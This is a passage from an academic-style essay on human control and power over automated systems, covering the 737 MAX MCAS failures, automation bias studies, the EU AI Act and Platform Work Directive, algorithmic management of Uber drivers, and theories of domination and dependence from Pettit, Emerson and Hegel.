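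Boeing's decisions are only part of the explanation. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian inquiry found nine contributing factors, and the House committee also blames the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the aircraft. Boeing had largely determined which responses the crew was likely to find, though it did not control the aircraft's pitch on the day because nobody at the company could see or correct it.

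### Applying the two conditions

MCAS failed the tracking condition. It responded to one faulty sensor and would have pushed the nose down whatever the nose's actual position. It also did not respond to the captain's reasons. His repeated trimming was good evidence that he wanted the nose up, but each press of the switch only delayed the next activation. MCAS did not track its designers' reasons either, because they did not want it to act in these circumstances.

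The tracing condition is harder to apply. The pilots knew that they would answer for the flight but had no way of understanding MCAS. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their equipment will let them do what they should. Since pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for most of that check, designers have a duty to make it possible. Boeing made the check impossible by leaving MCAS out of the manual, so much of the responsibility traces back to people at the company.

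It is less clear whether any particular person satisfies the tracing condition. If the chief project engineer did not fully understand MCAS, he does not meet the requirement to understand it. But the condition also accepts someone who was "in the position to understand", and he could presumably have asked. On that reading, a person can satisfy the condition without ever using that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably resist this, because they say that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to find someone to blame afterwards. Their wording seems too weak for that purpose.

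### When human reasons do not settle what to do

No reason counted in favour of pushing the nose down, so it was at least clear what MCAS should have been doing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that in many other cases it is not clear. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance.
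2. Often the reasons make several options acceptable without making any of them best.
3. These options are not equally good either, so the system cannot just toss a coin.
4. In such cases there is no balance of reasons for the system to act on.

The third step is the least obvious. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, and neither career is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but usually it doesn't.

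Kozlovski thinks a designer who gives every reason a numerical weight, so that one option always wins, invents a precision that the reasons do not have. He imagines software that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers, even though a commander might reasonably either negotiate with them or punish them.

The objection seems less damaging to tracking than he suggests. A system that always chooses an acceptable option, and would choose differently if that option became unacceptable, is still responding to reasons. But the objection does cause trouble for tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and not patient B, the doctor who follows it has to answer for the choice. She can say that A is younger, but other facts favoured B, and the real explanation may be a weighting that nobody told her about. Designers could have the system hand such cases back to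 her, but there would be a great many if they are as common as Kozlovski believes.

### What the human is there for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what it is for. She distinguishes five purposes, and they put the human in different places:

| Purpose | Where it puts the human |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show that a human reduces errors |
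| Responsibility and accountability | Anywhere in the chain, as long as the assignment is clear |
| Morality and dignity | At the final decision, for example to kill |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected, who need to be able to challenge a decision |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the public will see a human and trust the institution |

The last purpose may need only the appearance of control. Davidovic's example is a backup driver in a self-driving car who makes no measurable difference to safety but reassures pedestrians. Davidovic doesn't say whether reassurance is a good reason to have the driver. The danger is that an organisation puts someone there for appearances and then treats that person as though they had been responsible for safety.

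The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But a company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours can expect that person's attention to wander.

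After the 737 MAX crashes, some people likewise questioned the pilots' abilities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that each of the Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. But within two years, most of the public blame had moved from the pilots to Boeing. US prosecutors charged only one individual over the 737 MAX, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

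### Automation bias

The Lion Air crew fought MCAS without knowing what it was. Supervisors with plenty of time and information can instead fail by trusting a machine too much. This tendency to go along with a machine when its output conflicts with one's own judgement is called automation bias.

Tsamados and colleagues describe how human supervisors can end up in control only on paper. The longer a system performs well, the more its operators trust it and the less they practise doing the task themselves. The operators then respond badly when the system fails, and the organisation may conclude that it needs more automation.

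In a 2025 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult or ignore a chatbot's suggestions, and all had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered suggestions. Neither the right to ignore bad advice nor training in spotting it fully protected the doctors. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it does not show that the chatbot was harmful overall.

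In the other experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people chose between job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. An employer who keeps a human in charge of the final choice may therefore get much the same decisions as one who lets the AI choose.

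### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to secure the ability to supervise as well as the authority. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

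- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

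These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The first two requirements address what went wrong on flight 610 more directly than a stop button does, although the Act leaves aircraft almost entirely to aviation law. The requirement on automation bias looks weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to check a chatbot's answers, but they still missed many of its errors. People who are aware of the bias still need time to check each case, and Article 14 sets no minimum for that.

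### When supervision works

The case of Flight 610 also provides evidence for supervision. The day before, pilots who had never been told about MCAS brought the same aircraft under control when it had the same fault. The main difference seems to have been a third pilot who did not have to read the checklist or answer the radio. This was only one flight, and he was there by chance, but it suggests that spare attention can matter as much as skill.

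Changing the machine is more reliable. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a wrong reading, and that pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. None of these changes requires faster or better pilots. The third restores a simple override, because a pilot would pull back on the column anyway. Boeing had an obvious interest in saying that the problem was solved, but the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

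Designers can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. They would also test whether drivers are able and motivated to take over when alerted, and change training and licensing accordingly.

Tsamados and colleagues would go further and replace supervision with teamwork, in which people and AI systems share a task and can change roles as it develops. They think this suits systems built on large general-purpose models, because people already instruct these models in ordinary language as they work. The person stays engaged and is less likely to lose track of what the system is doing. This is mainly an argument about how control ought to work, and it needs evidence from actual teams.

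Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. An AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 when two radiologists read every image without it. False alarms hardly increased, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial measured how well the radiologists and AI did together, not how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so they may still have had some automation bias. But the design gave them more time for the high-risk images.

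Some systems leave no time for supervision. Davidovic's example is a ship's defences against missiles or swarms of drones, which are valuable because they act faster than people can. A person watching the screen adds little to safety, so control has to come earlier, from whoever decides when and where to switch the system on. Some military lawyers think that commanders who follow the usual procedures for choosing targets already have this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that it is possible in principle but doubt that commanders currently have it. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge how it will behave around civilians, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could deactivate it in time.

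## Unequal power and the people behind the machine

The commander who switches on a ship's automatic defences and the sailor watching the screen are both human, but they hold very different positions. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that a craftsman makes use of a tool, whereas in the factory the machine makes use of the worker. Taken literally, this reverses the usual direction of control, as when a weaver at a power loom has to keep up with the loom.

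But somebody chose the loom's speed, and Marx wrote in the same chapter that the machinery helps to make up the power of the "master", meaning the owner. Suppose the owner wants forty yards of cloth a day from each loom. An overseer measures the cloth every evening, speeds up the looms when output drops and dismisses weavers who fall behind. The owner then uses the loom to control the pace it sets for the weaver.

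Asking whether "humans" control "the machine" therefore leaves out one of the three parties. Research on trust in robots usually makes a similar omission by considering only a user and a robot. *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the deployer, whom the user regards as responsible for the robot. A worker may distrust a reliable robot because she distrusts her employer's reasons for buying it. People also seem to consider the deployer when they assign blame. Cameron and colleagues cite research in which people shifted blame for a mistake from a robot to its owner, but not from a human worker to her manager.

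They also describe a task, run with both university volunteers and manufacturing workers, in which people used a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes. The volunteers saw little risk in taking part, because their performance didn't affect their studies or jobs. A factory worker might reasonably wonder who else would see her times and errors.

The deployer and the subject can be the same person. A runner who sets a treadmill to hold her pulse at 130 is both, and she can step off. App-based driving is a harder case because the deployer is a company and the subject is a driver who needs the work.

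### Power through machines

Lazar calls computer systems that people use to exercise power over others "automatic authorities". He thinks they let fewer people have larger effects on more of other people's lives. For example, when a customer missed a car payment, the lender used to rely on debt collectors, who did not always succeed. Software can now disable the car until the customer pays. Even if the penalty is no harsher than before, it is much more certain, so it weighs more heavily in her decisions.

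Machines can also concentrate power. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and American courts have used it when deciding on bail. Lazar points out that people could previously influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and higher courts. Now the head of the company behind COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

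Even if a company uses such power well, Lazar argues, people subject to it can also ask whether it follows fair procedures that let them understand and contest decisions, and whether the people exercising it have the authority to do so. He calls these the "how" and "who" questions, and the question of whether the results are good the "what" question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that phone apps used to warn people of contact with an infected person. It protected privacy but gave little help to the health workers who traced contacts by hand. Even if this was the right balance, Lazar thinks public health authorities should have chosen it.

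His closing definition of "power over" adds that A can significantly affect B "but not vice versa", which would make power one-way by definition. The formula he starts from, on which A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, has no such clause and seems better without it. Weavers can ruin an owner's season by striking, but that does not mean the owner had no power over them the week before. The power asymmetry is what matters in the mill. It is a lasting inequality in what each side can do to the other, and it can exist even when both sides have some power.

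### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices that are hers to make, whether or not he does. A slave with a kind master may go years without an unwelcome order, but he still needs the master's permission to live as he does, and has reason to keep the master in a good mood.

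One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's later examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her not to return it without a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on terms that he set and can change.

Domination is different from control. A treadmill can control a runner's pulse without anyone dominating her, and a kind master dominates his slave even if he does not hold any part of the slave's life at a goal value. Showing that a machine controls someone therefore does not show that anyone has wronged her, and a company that rarely intervenes in its workers' choices may still dominate them.

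Lazar mentions a rival view, which he attributes to Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, that freedom depends on the *risk* of interference. On this view, a slave whose master will almost certainly stay kind has lost less freedom than Pettit claims. The dispute affects how well a company accused of dominating its drivers could defend itself by answering that it closes very few accounts. That answer is relevant if risk is what matters, but Pettit would ask what stops the company from closing more.

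Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies Pettit's idea to AI. Maas divides people into the "shapers" of a system, who develop and deploy it, and the "affected", who use it or live with its results. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living under someone's superior and unaccountable power is domination.
2. The shapers make decisions about the system that affect everyone else, so their power is superior.
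3. Nobody may be able to say why a machine-learning system produced a given result, which leaves gaps in accountability.
4. Laws, markets and other social structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for the affected to challenge them.
5. So the shapers dominate the affected.

*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms threaten freedom in the same sense, because they can influence people who have little power over them in return.

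The third step is weaker than it looks, because a system can be obscure and still leave someone accountable. A court could make a hospital pay for every injury caused by a machine that no one understands. A rule can also be clear even when no one has to answer for it. When Uber raised its share of British fares from 20% to 25%, every driver could follow the arithmetic, but understanding the change did not enable them to do anything about it. Maas would probably agree, having argued that making a system easier to explain does not by itself end domination. The argument would be stronger if it relied directly on the lack of accountability and treated obscurity as one obstacle to it.

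### Four inequalities

"Unequal power" is still too vague to compare one machine with another. A deployer and a subject can be unequal in at least four respects:

- *Who sets the goals.* Someone decides what the machine is to achieve and can change it later.
- *Who sees the data.* One side may know what the machine records and how it uses it, while the other has to guess.
- *Who can override.* This includes reversing a single decision as well as stopping the machine.
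- *Who can leave.* A person who can walk away at little cost has less to fear from the other three.

Unequal knowledge and unequal ability to leave don't always go together. An offender with an electronic tag might see every location it records and still be unable to take it off. A chess player who pays for an online analysis program knows nothing about how it works but can cancel tomorrow. The offender seems much closer to being dominated, although the chess player knows less about the system.

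### How an app manages a driver

In 2016, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark published *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, an early study of how this works for drivers. They followed Uber drivers in the United States for nine months, mainly by reading their online forums, and interviewed seven of them.

Uber drivers had about fifteen seconds to accept a trip offer on their phones, usually without seeing the destination. Passengers rated them after each trip, and a driver whose average fell below a threshold, often around 4.6 out of 5, could lose access to the app. Uber described the drivers as independent entrepreneurs, but Rosenblat and Stark concluded that the company had considerable indirect control over how drivers worked, and that this control relied on Uber knowing far more than the drivers did. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common any particular experience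 was, but the study identified the main parts of the system.

Uber's app used a feedback loop on its drivers, like the traffic light that turns red for speeding cars. Evidence in a British case that reached the Supreme Court in 2021 showed that Uber tracked what share of offers each driver accepted. If the share dropped too low, the app sent warnings, and if it did not recover, the app logged the driver out for ten minutes.

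Uber's "surge" pricing works differently, by raising fares when passengers outnumber available cars. When a concert ends, higher fares attract drivers to the area and the shortage eases. Any one driver can ignore the surge and go home. The company can therefore regulate how many drivers are nearby without controlling where any particular driver goes. This is a good example of Lazar's point about small effects on many people.

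Drivers can lose their accounts because of low ratings or because software flags them for suspected fraud. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal took Uber to court in the Netherlands over such flags. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several of them had been little more than symbolic. The reviewers in those cases had only nominal control over decisions that harmed the drivers.

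For a British driver in recent years, the four inequalities look something like this:

| Respect | The company | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Decides how the app sets fares, pay and the order of offers | Decides when to work and which offers to take |
| Seeing data | Sees every trip, fare and refusal | Sees her own offers and pay |
| Overriding | Can change the formula or close her account | Can decline an offer or appeal |
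| Leaving | Can replace her from a very large pool of drivers | Can log off at any time, but loses her income from the app |

The driver has real choices in every row, but the company sets the terms on which she makes them, and she can do little to change those terms by herself.

### An audit of Uber's pay

Drivers in Britain have used data protection law to obtain more of their data, with help from the non-profit organisation Worker Info Exchange. An Oxford-led team worked with the organisation on *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which analyses records from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

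Until 2023, British drivers knew Uber's share of each fare. That year Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and Uber barred drivers from asking passengers. In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but still not its share of each fare.

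| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for offers | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, counting only trips and the drive to the passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They leave out drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares the period from 2020 to early 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024. Its figures are before Uber's other costs, so they aren't profit.

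Uber has said that its average share of fares remained stable, and the audit confirms that it stayed at 25%. But Uber took a larger share of higher fares. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Drivers also earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's share was highest.

Of the 114 drivers with records covering the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for an offer than carrying passengers. This waiting costs Uber very little, because it pays drivers only from when they accept a trip.

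The audit does not prove that dynamic pricing caused the drop in pay. The number of drivers and the demand for trips were also changing, and drivers who request their records may have had more problems with Uber than other drivers. The evidence that pay became unpredictable is also mixed. The team trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Binns and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. Yet a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. The score of −54 may therefore be partly due to the model rather than to changes in how Uber set pay.

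One driver told the researchers that whenever offers stopped coming, he wondered whether the app was punishing him for the two he had just refused. He could refuse two more and see what happened, as in Powers's test, but the weather, the demand and the number of other drivers would also be changing. The company can make the same comparison across thousands of drivers. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus would include "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour.

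Ordinary employers use such software too. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. These programs include simple tools such as time trackers, so the figures do not mean that most firms manage people as Uber does. Managers often thought the software improved their decisions, but 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% worried that they could not easily follow the software's logic.

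### Drivers who fool the app

Drivers sometimes use surge pricing to their own advantage. WJLA, a television station in Washington, reported in 2019 that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two before a flight's passengers came out. The app registered a shortage of cars and raised the fare, and the drivers then logged back on to collect the higher price.

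The trick is much like putting a candle under a thermostat's sensor. The drivers had a price in mind, watched for it and acted to bring it about, so for those few minutes they controlled the fare through the company's own algorithm. The example also counts against the idea that control runs only from the company to the drivers.

The drivers' influence was limited. They affected one price at one airport for a short time, and each had a reason to cheat the others, because anyone who stayed logged on would get the next passenger. Only the company could rewrite the formula. The trick might not work at all under dynamic pricing, because a higher fare no longer guarantees higher pay for the driver.

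Drivers have had a more lasting effect through the courts. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, and that their working time included time spent logged on and ready to accept a trip. Uber changed some of its practices, but the ruling did not give drivers control over how the company measured their work. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still did not pay for waiting time.

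### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, addresses each of the four inequalities. It also presumes that a worker is an employee where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well.

| Inequality | What the Directive requires | What remains |
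|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about new automated systems and major changes | The platform can listen and go ahead anyway |
| Seeing data | Platforms must disclose what they monitor, which factors drive decisions and how much each one matters | Workers need time and expertise to use the information |
| Overriding | A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks | The human works for the platform |
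| Leaving | Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them | Another platform has to exist and value them |

The Directive also limits what platforms may learn about workers. Platforms may not collect data on workers who are off duty, process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union. They must also provide a private, unmonitored way for workers to contact each other, which drivers might use to plan logging off together.

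How well a requirement for a human decision works depends on the position of the person making it. The symbolic reviews in the Amsterdam case would satisfy a rule that only required a person somewhere in the process. The Directive goes further by requiring enough staff with the competence and authority to override the software, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. Like the AI Act, it sets no minimum time for each case.

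Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Only four of the 27, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey reported by the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them.

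Even a country that meets the deadline may protect its drivers poorly. Estonia's minister for economic affairs said that his country would adopt only the required minimum, according to ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*. In the same report, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology described heavy lobbying by platforms and little sign of workers' representatives in the talks. The unequal power to set goals was thus also present in the negotiations over the law meant to reduce it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that a researcher at the European trade unions' institute feared the Czech government would use the Directive as a pretext for weakening labour law in other sectors.

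In 2026, California adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban covers only firing, so a company could obey it and still let software decide how much work a driver gets. A driver who receives hardly any offers may leave without being fired.

### Does the machine drop out?

Everything so far may suggest that machines have no power at all. Someone who holds this view would say that Uber's app is just a complicated loom, and would argue as follows:

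1. A machine pursues only goals that people have delegated to it.
2. Whoever sets such a goal, and can change it, has all the power over others that comes from pursuing it.
3. So only people have power over people, and machines have none.

This argument has considerable merit. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which food couriers saw management by the Wolt app as less harsh than Uber's. Both companies manage people through software, so the harshness seems to depend on how a company chooses to use it. The argument also makes a common excuse harder to use, since a manager who says that "the algorithm" cut someone's pay may be hiding his own decision.

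The second premise is harder to defend when the deployer does not know what the machine is doing. Suppose a company uses a program that learns from past trips which offers each driver will accept. The company tells it only to fill every trip as cheaply as possible. After a few months, the program offers the least to drivers who rarely refuse, many of whom have rent due. Nobody chose this rule, and nobody at the company has noticed it.

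The company controls its costs, because its managers would notice if costs rose and would adjust the program. But they don't control which drivers earn less, because if the burden moved to different drivers at the same total cost, they wouldn't notice or correct it. A driver who wants this fixed should go to the company, which can change the program's goal. But nothing anyone there intended explains why she earned less than her neighbour this morning.

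Lazar argues that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise and is not under the effective control of another agent. The imagined pay program meets the first two conditions but probably not the third. The company cannot predict or explain the program's offers, but it could still set a minimum payment within a day or stop the program. The third condition would be much closer to being met if the company could discover the damage only after it was done, or could no longer operate without the program.

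Lazar also says that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users, but his own test seems to make them less clear. No employee can supervise each reply as the chatbot writes it, but the company can retrain the model or withdraw it. Whether the company has "effective control" therefore depends on whether the question is about single replies or the chatbot's general behaviour.

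A machine can also make a form of power possible without holding any power itself. *Computational authority in platform society* (Airoldi, 2023) distinguishes several forms of machine-learning power, including hidden coercion and the authority that people grant to a computer's output. The chapter quotes Latour's complaint that we cannot understand domination by looking only at relations between people. Uber, for example, has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and no company could afford enough human managers to set a separate price for every trip they make. The power to set those prices would not exist without the software, even if all of it belongs to the company.

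A deployer's ignorance is also no defence against the charge of domination. A man whose dog obeys nobody has less control over it than a good trainer would, but he still decides whether to open the gate, and his neighbours are at his mercy. They may even be worse off than Pettit's slave, whose kind master can at least be relied on to do what he intends. The dog's owner may mean well and still be unable to keep them safe.

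Under the Platform Work Directive, when software has contributed to a decision to close someone's account, the platform must generally give that person its reasons in writing by the day the closure takes effect. The Directive makes no exception for a platform that does not understand its own software, so someone there has to find a reason they can defend or leave the account open.

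## Dependence and the weakness of those who command

Someone who gives orders can be weaker than the people who carry them out. A man who has never learned to cook, drive or pay a bill may give orders to servants he could not manage without for a week. If they all walked out, he might be in more trouble than they were. Uber, by contrast, sets the terms for its drivers and is also much stronger than any one of them.

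The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of such cases in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He thought that calling someone "powerful" tells us nothing until we add over whom, because power belongs to the relation between two parties, who may be people or groups. He defined his two main terms roughly like this:

- *Dependence.* A depends on B more the more A wants something that B can provide or prevent, and less the easier it is for A to get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too.
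- *Power.* A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries.

His central claim is that each party's power equals the other's dependence. If P(A,B) is A's power over B, and D(B,A) is B's dependence on A, then:

P(A,B) = D(B,A) and P(B,A) = D(A,B)

Power therefore usually runs both ways, and A's advantage over B is P(A,B) − P(B,A). Equal powers do not cancel out. If two business partners would each be ruined without the other, neither has an advantage, but each can get a great deal out of the other. The equations contain no term for who gives the orders.

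### A hospital that cannot leave its supplier

Suppose a hospital buys a system that schedules its operations. The hospital decides which patients come first, and the supplier keeps the system running. With the system, the hospital carries out 600 operations a week, each worth £1,000 to the hospital. If the supplier withdrew in the first year, the clerks who used to schedule by hand could still fit in 570. By the sixth year most of those clerks have left, and the hospital could manage only 240 if the supplier withdrew.

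The supplier makes £25,000 a week from the contract. In the first year it has no other customers. By the sixth it has a waiting list, and the next hospital on it would bring in £20,000.

Emerson left it to research to settle how wanting something and having alternatives combine, but money gives a rough measure:

| Weekly loss if the contract ended | First year | Sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | £30,000 | £360,000 |
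| Supplier | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| Supplier's advantage | £5,000 | £355,000 |

The hospital would accept a price rise up to the size of its loss rather than leave, at least until it could train new clerks or install another system. The hospital gives the same orders in the sixth year as in the first, and the system obeys them just as well. But the supplier's advantage has grown about seventyfold, without any hostile act by the company.

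Emerson lists four kinds of change that would reduce such an advantage. The hospital could want less from the system, for example by accepting longer waits for surgery. It could keep an alternative available, for instance by having a few clerks draw up a schedule by hand every month. It could make the supplier value its business more, perhaps by agreeing to serve as its showcase. Or it could join with other hospitals and bargain as a single customer, so that the supplier could no longer replace one with another.

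He distinguishes these from "cost reduction," in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Winner's teachers, who came to value whatever their marking machine could mark, are a similar case. Managers who come to see the supplier's terms as normal for hospitals may feel better about them, but the supplier can still double the price.

Emerson's account gives no grounds for attributing any of this power to the scheduling system itself. On that account, power shows only when one party demands something that the other would rather refuse, and the system demands nothing. Treating the system as a party also gives the wrong result for the hospital, whose power over the system would have to equal the system's dependence on it. A system that wants nothing depends on nobody in this sense, so the hospital would have no power over it, yet a clerk can change its priorities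 in seconds. Emerson's theory measures how far one party can move another that might resist, and the hospital doesn't need that kind of power over its software because it already has control.

The supplier has power because it can threaten to withdraw. If it goes bankrupt and nobody takes over the business, the hospital still needs a working system just as badly, but nobody can use that need to get anything out of the hospital. The same is true if the hospital relies on free software that no one can withdraw, since the software can still fail. Dependence gives someone power only if they can supply or withhold the thing on conditions. A good contract may protect the hospital against a greedy supplier, but the hospital still needs the clerks in case the system breaks down.

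### Hegel's master and servant

The hospital's loss in pounds leaves out what happens to the people who stop doing the work. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel discussed this in a famous passage of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). His argument is difficult, and readers disagree about it, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People can be certain of themselves as free, self-aware beings only if another such being recognises them as one.
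2. When two people meet, each wants this recognition without having to return it, and they fight for it at the risk of their lives.
3. One gives in out of fear of death and becomes the servant. The other becomes the master.
4. The master now gets recognition, but only from someone he does not regard as an equal, so it cannot give him what he fought for.
5. The servant works on things, while the master only consumes them. By shaping the world, the servant discovers what he can do.
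6. The master therefore ends up dependent on the servant, while the servant has gained a kind of independence.

In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem with automation is that we remain masters, and that it threatens to make us vulnerable, alienated and automated ones. This differs from the long-standing warning that robots will enslave us.

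A hospital manager could be vulnerable, alienated and automated at once. She is vulnerable because she needs the scheduling system every morning. She is alienated if she knows the operating theatres only as coloured blocks on a screen. Coeckelbergh uses a definition of work as mixing one's labour with nature. Under this definition, watching a machine is not work, but repairing it is, because repair takes know-how. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is less alienated than the manager, since she still largely controls the action. The manager may also be an automated master if she clicks "accept" on every schedule, because her approval has become one more step in the routine.

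Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument. He is uneasy about the talk of slavery and what it assumes about people and technology. For instance, the picture of master and slave suggests two separate parties, whereas Verbeek's ultrasound scanner helps turn parents into people with a decision to make. Coeckelbergh still thinks the picture is useful for drawing attention to relations between humans, including who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

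In the hospital, the supplier's engineers learn how the system behaves by shaping it, while the clerks forget how to work without it. If anyone resembles Hegel's servant, it is probably the engineers, although their employer may get most of the benefit.

### A servant that wants nothing

A machine neither seeks recognition nor gives it, so the fight for recognition that Hegel describes could never begin. In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, Navon (2021) argues that today's social robots, which he calls "mindless humanoids", feel no indignity at being someone's slave. He is more worried about the owner, who may get used to treating human-like things as objects and then treat people the same way.

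Some philosophers think Hegel's account can apply to machines that aren't conscious. Nolen Gertz, in *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016), describes soldiers who name their robots, protect them and risk their lives to save them. In later work he argues that the other party in Hegel's first encounter only has to *appear* conscious. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, prefers a one-sided model, in which a person can recognise a machine that is unaware of being recognised.

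These replies make it plausible that people can recognise machines. But Hegel's master needs to *receive* recognition, and the soldier who risks his life for a robot gets none back. Hegel's master was dissatisfied with praise from someone who had little choice about giving it, and a chatbot designed to please its user seems an even worse source, even if its praise may look like recognition.

The objection removes the servant's side of the story, in which he fights, works and comes to know himself. But the master still gets no worthwhile recognition and still relies on something else to do what he no longer does himself. How much this weakens him depends partly on whether he could do the work himself again, which researchers can test.

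### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

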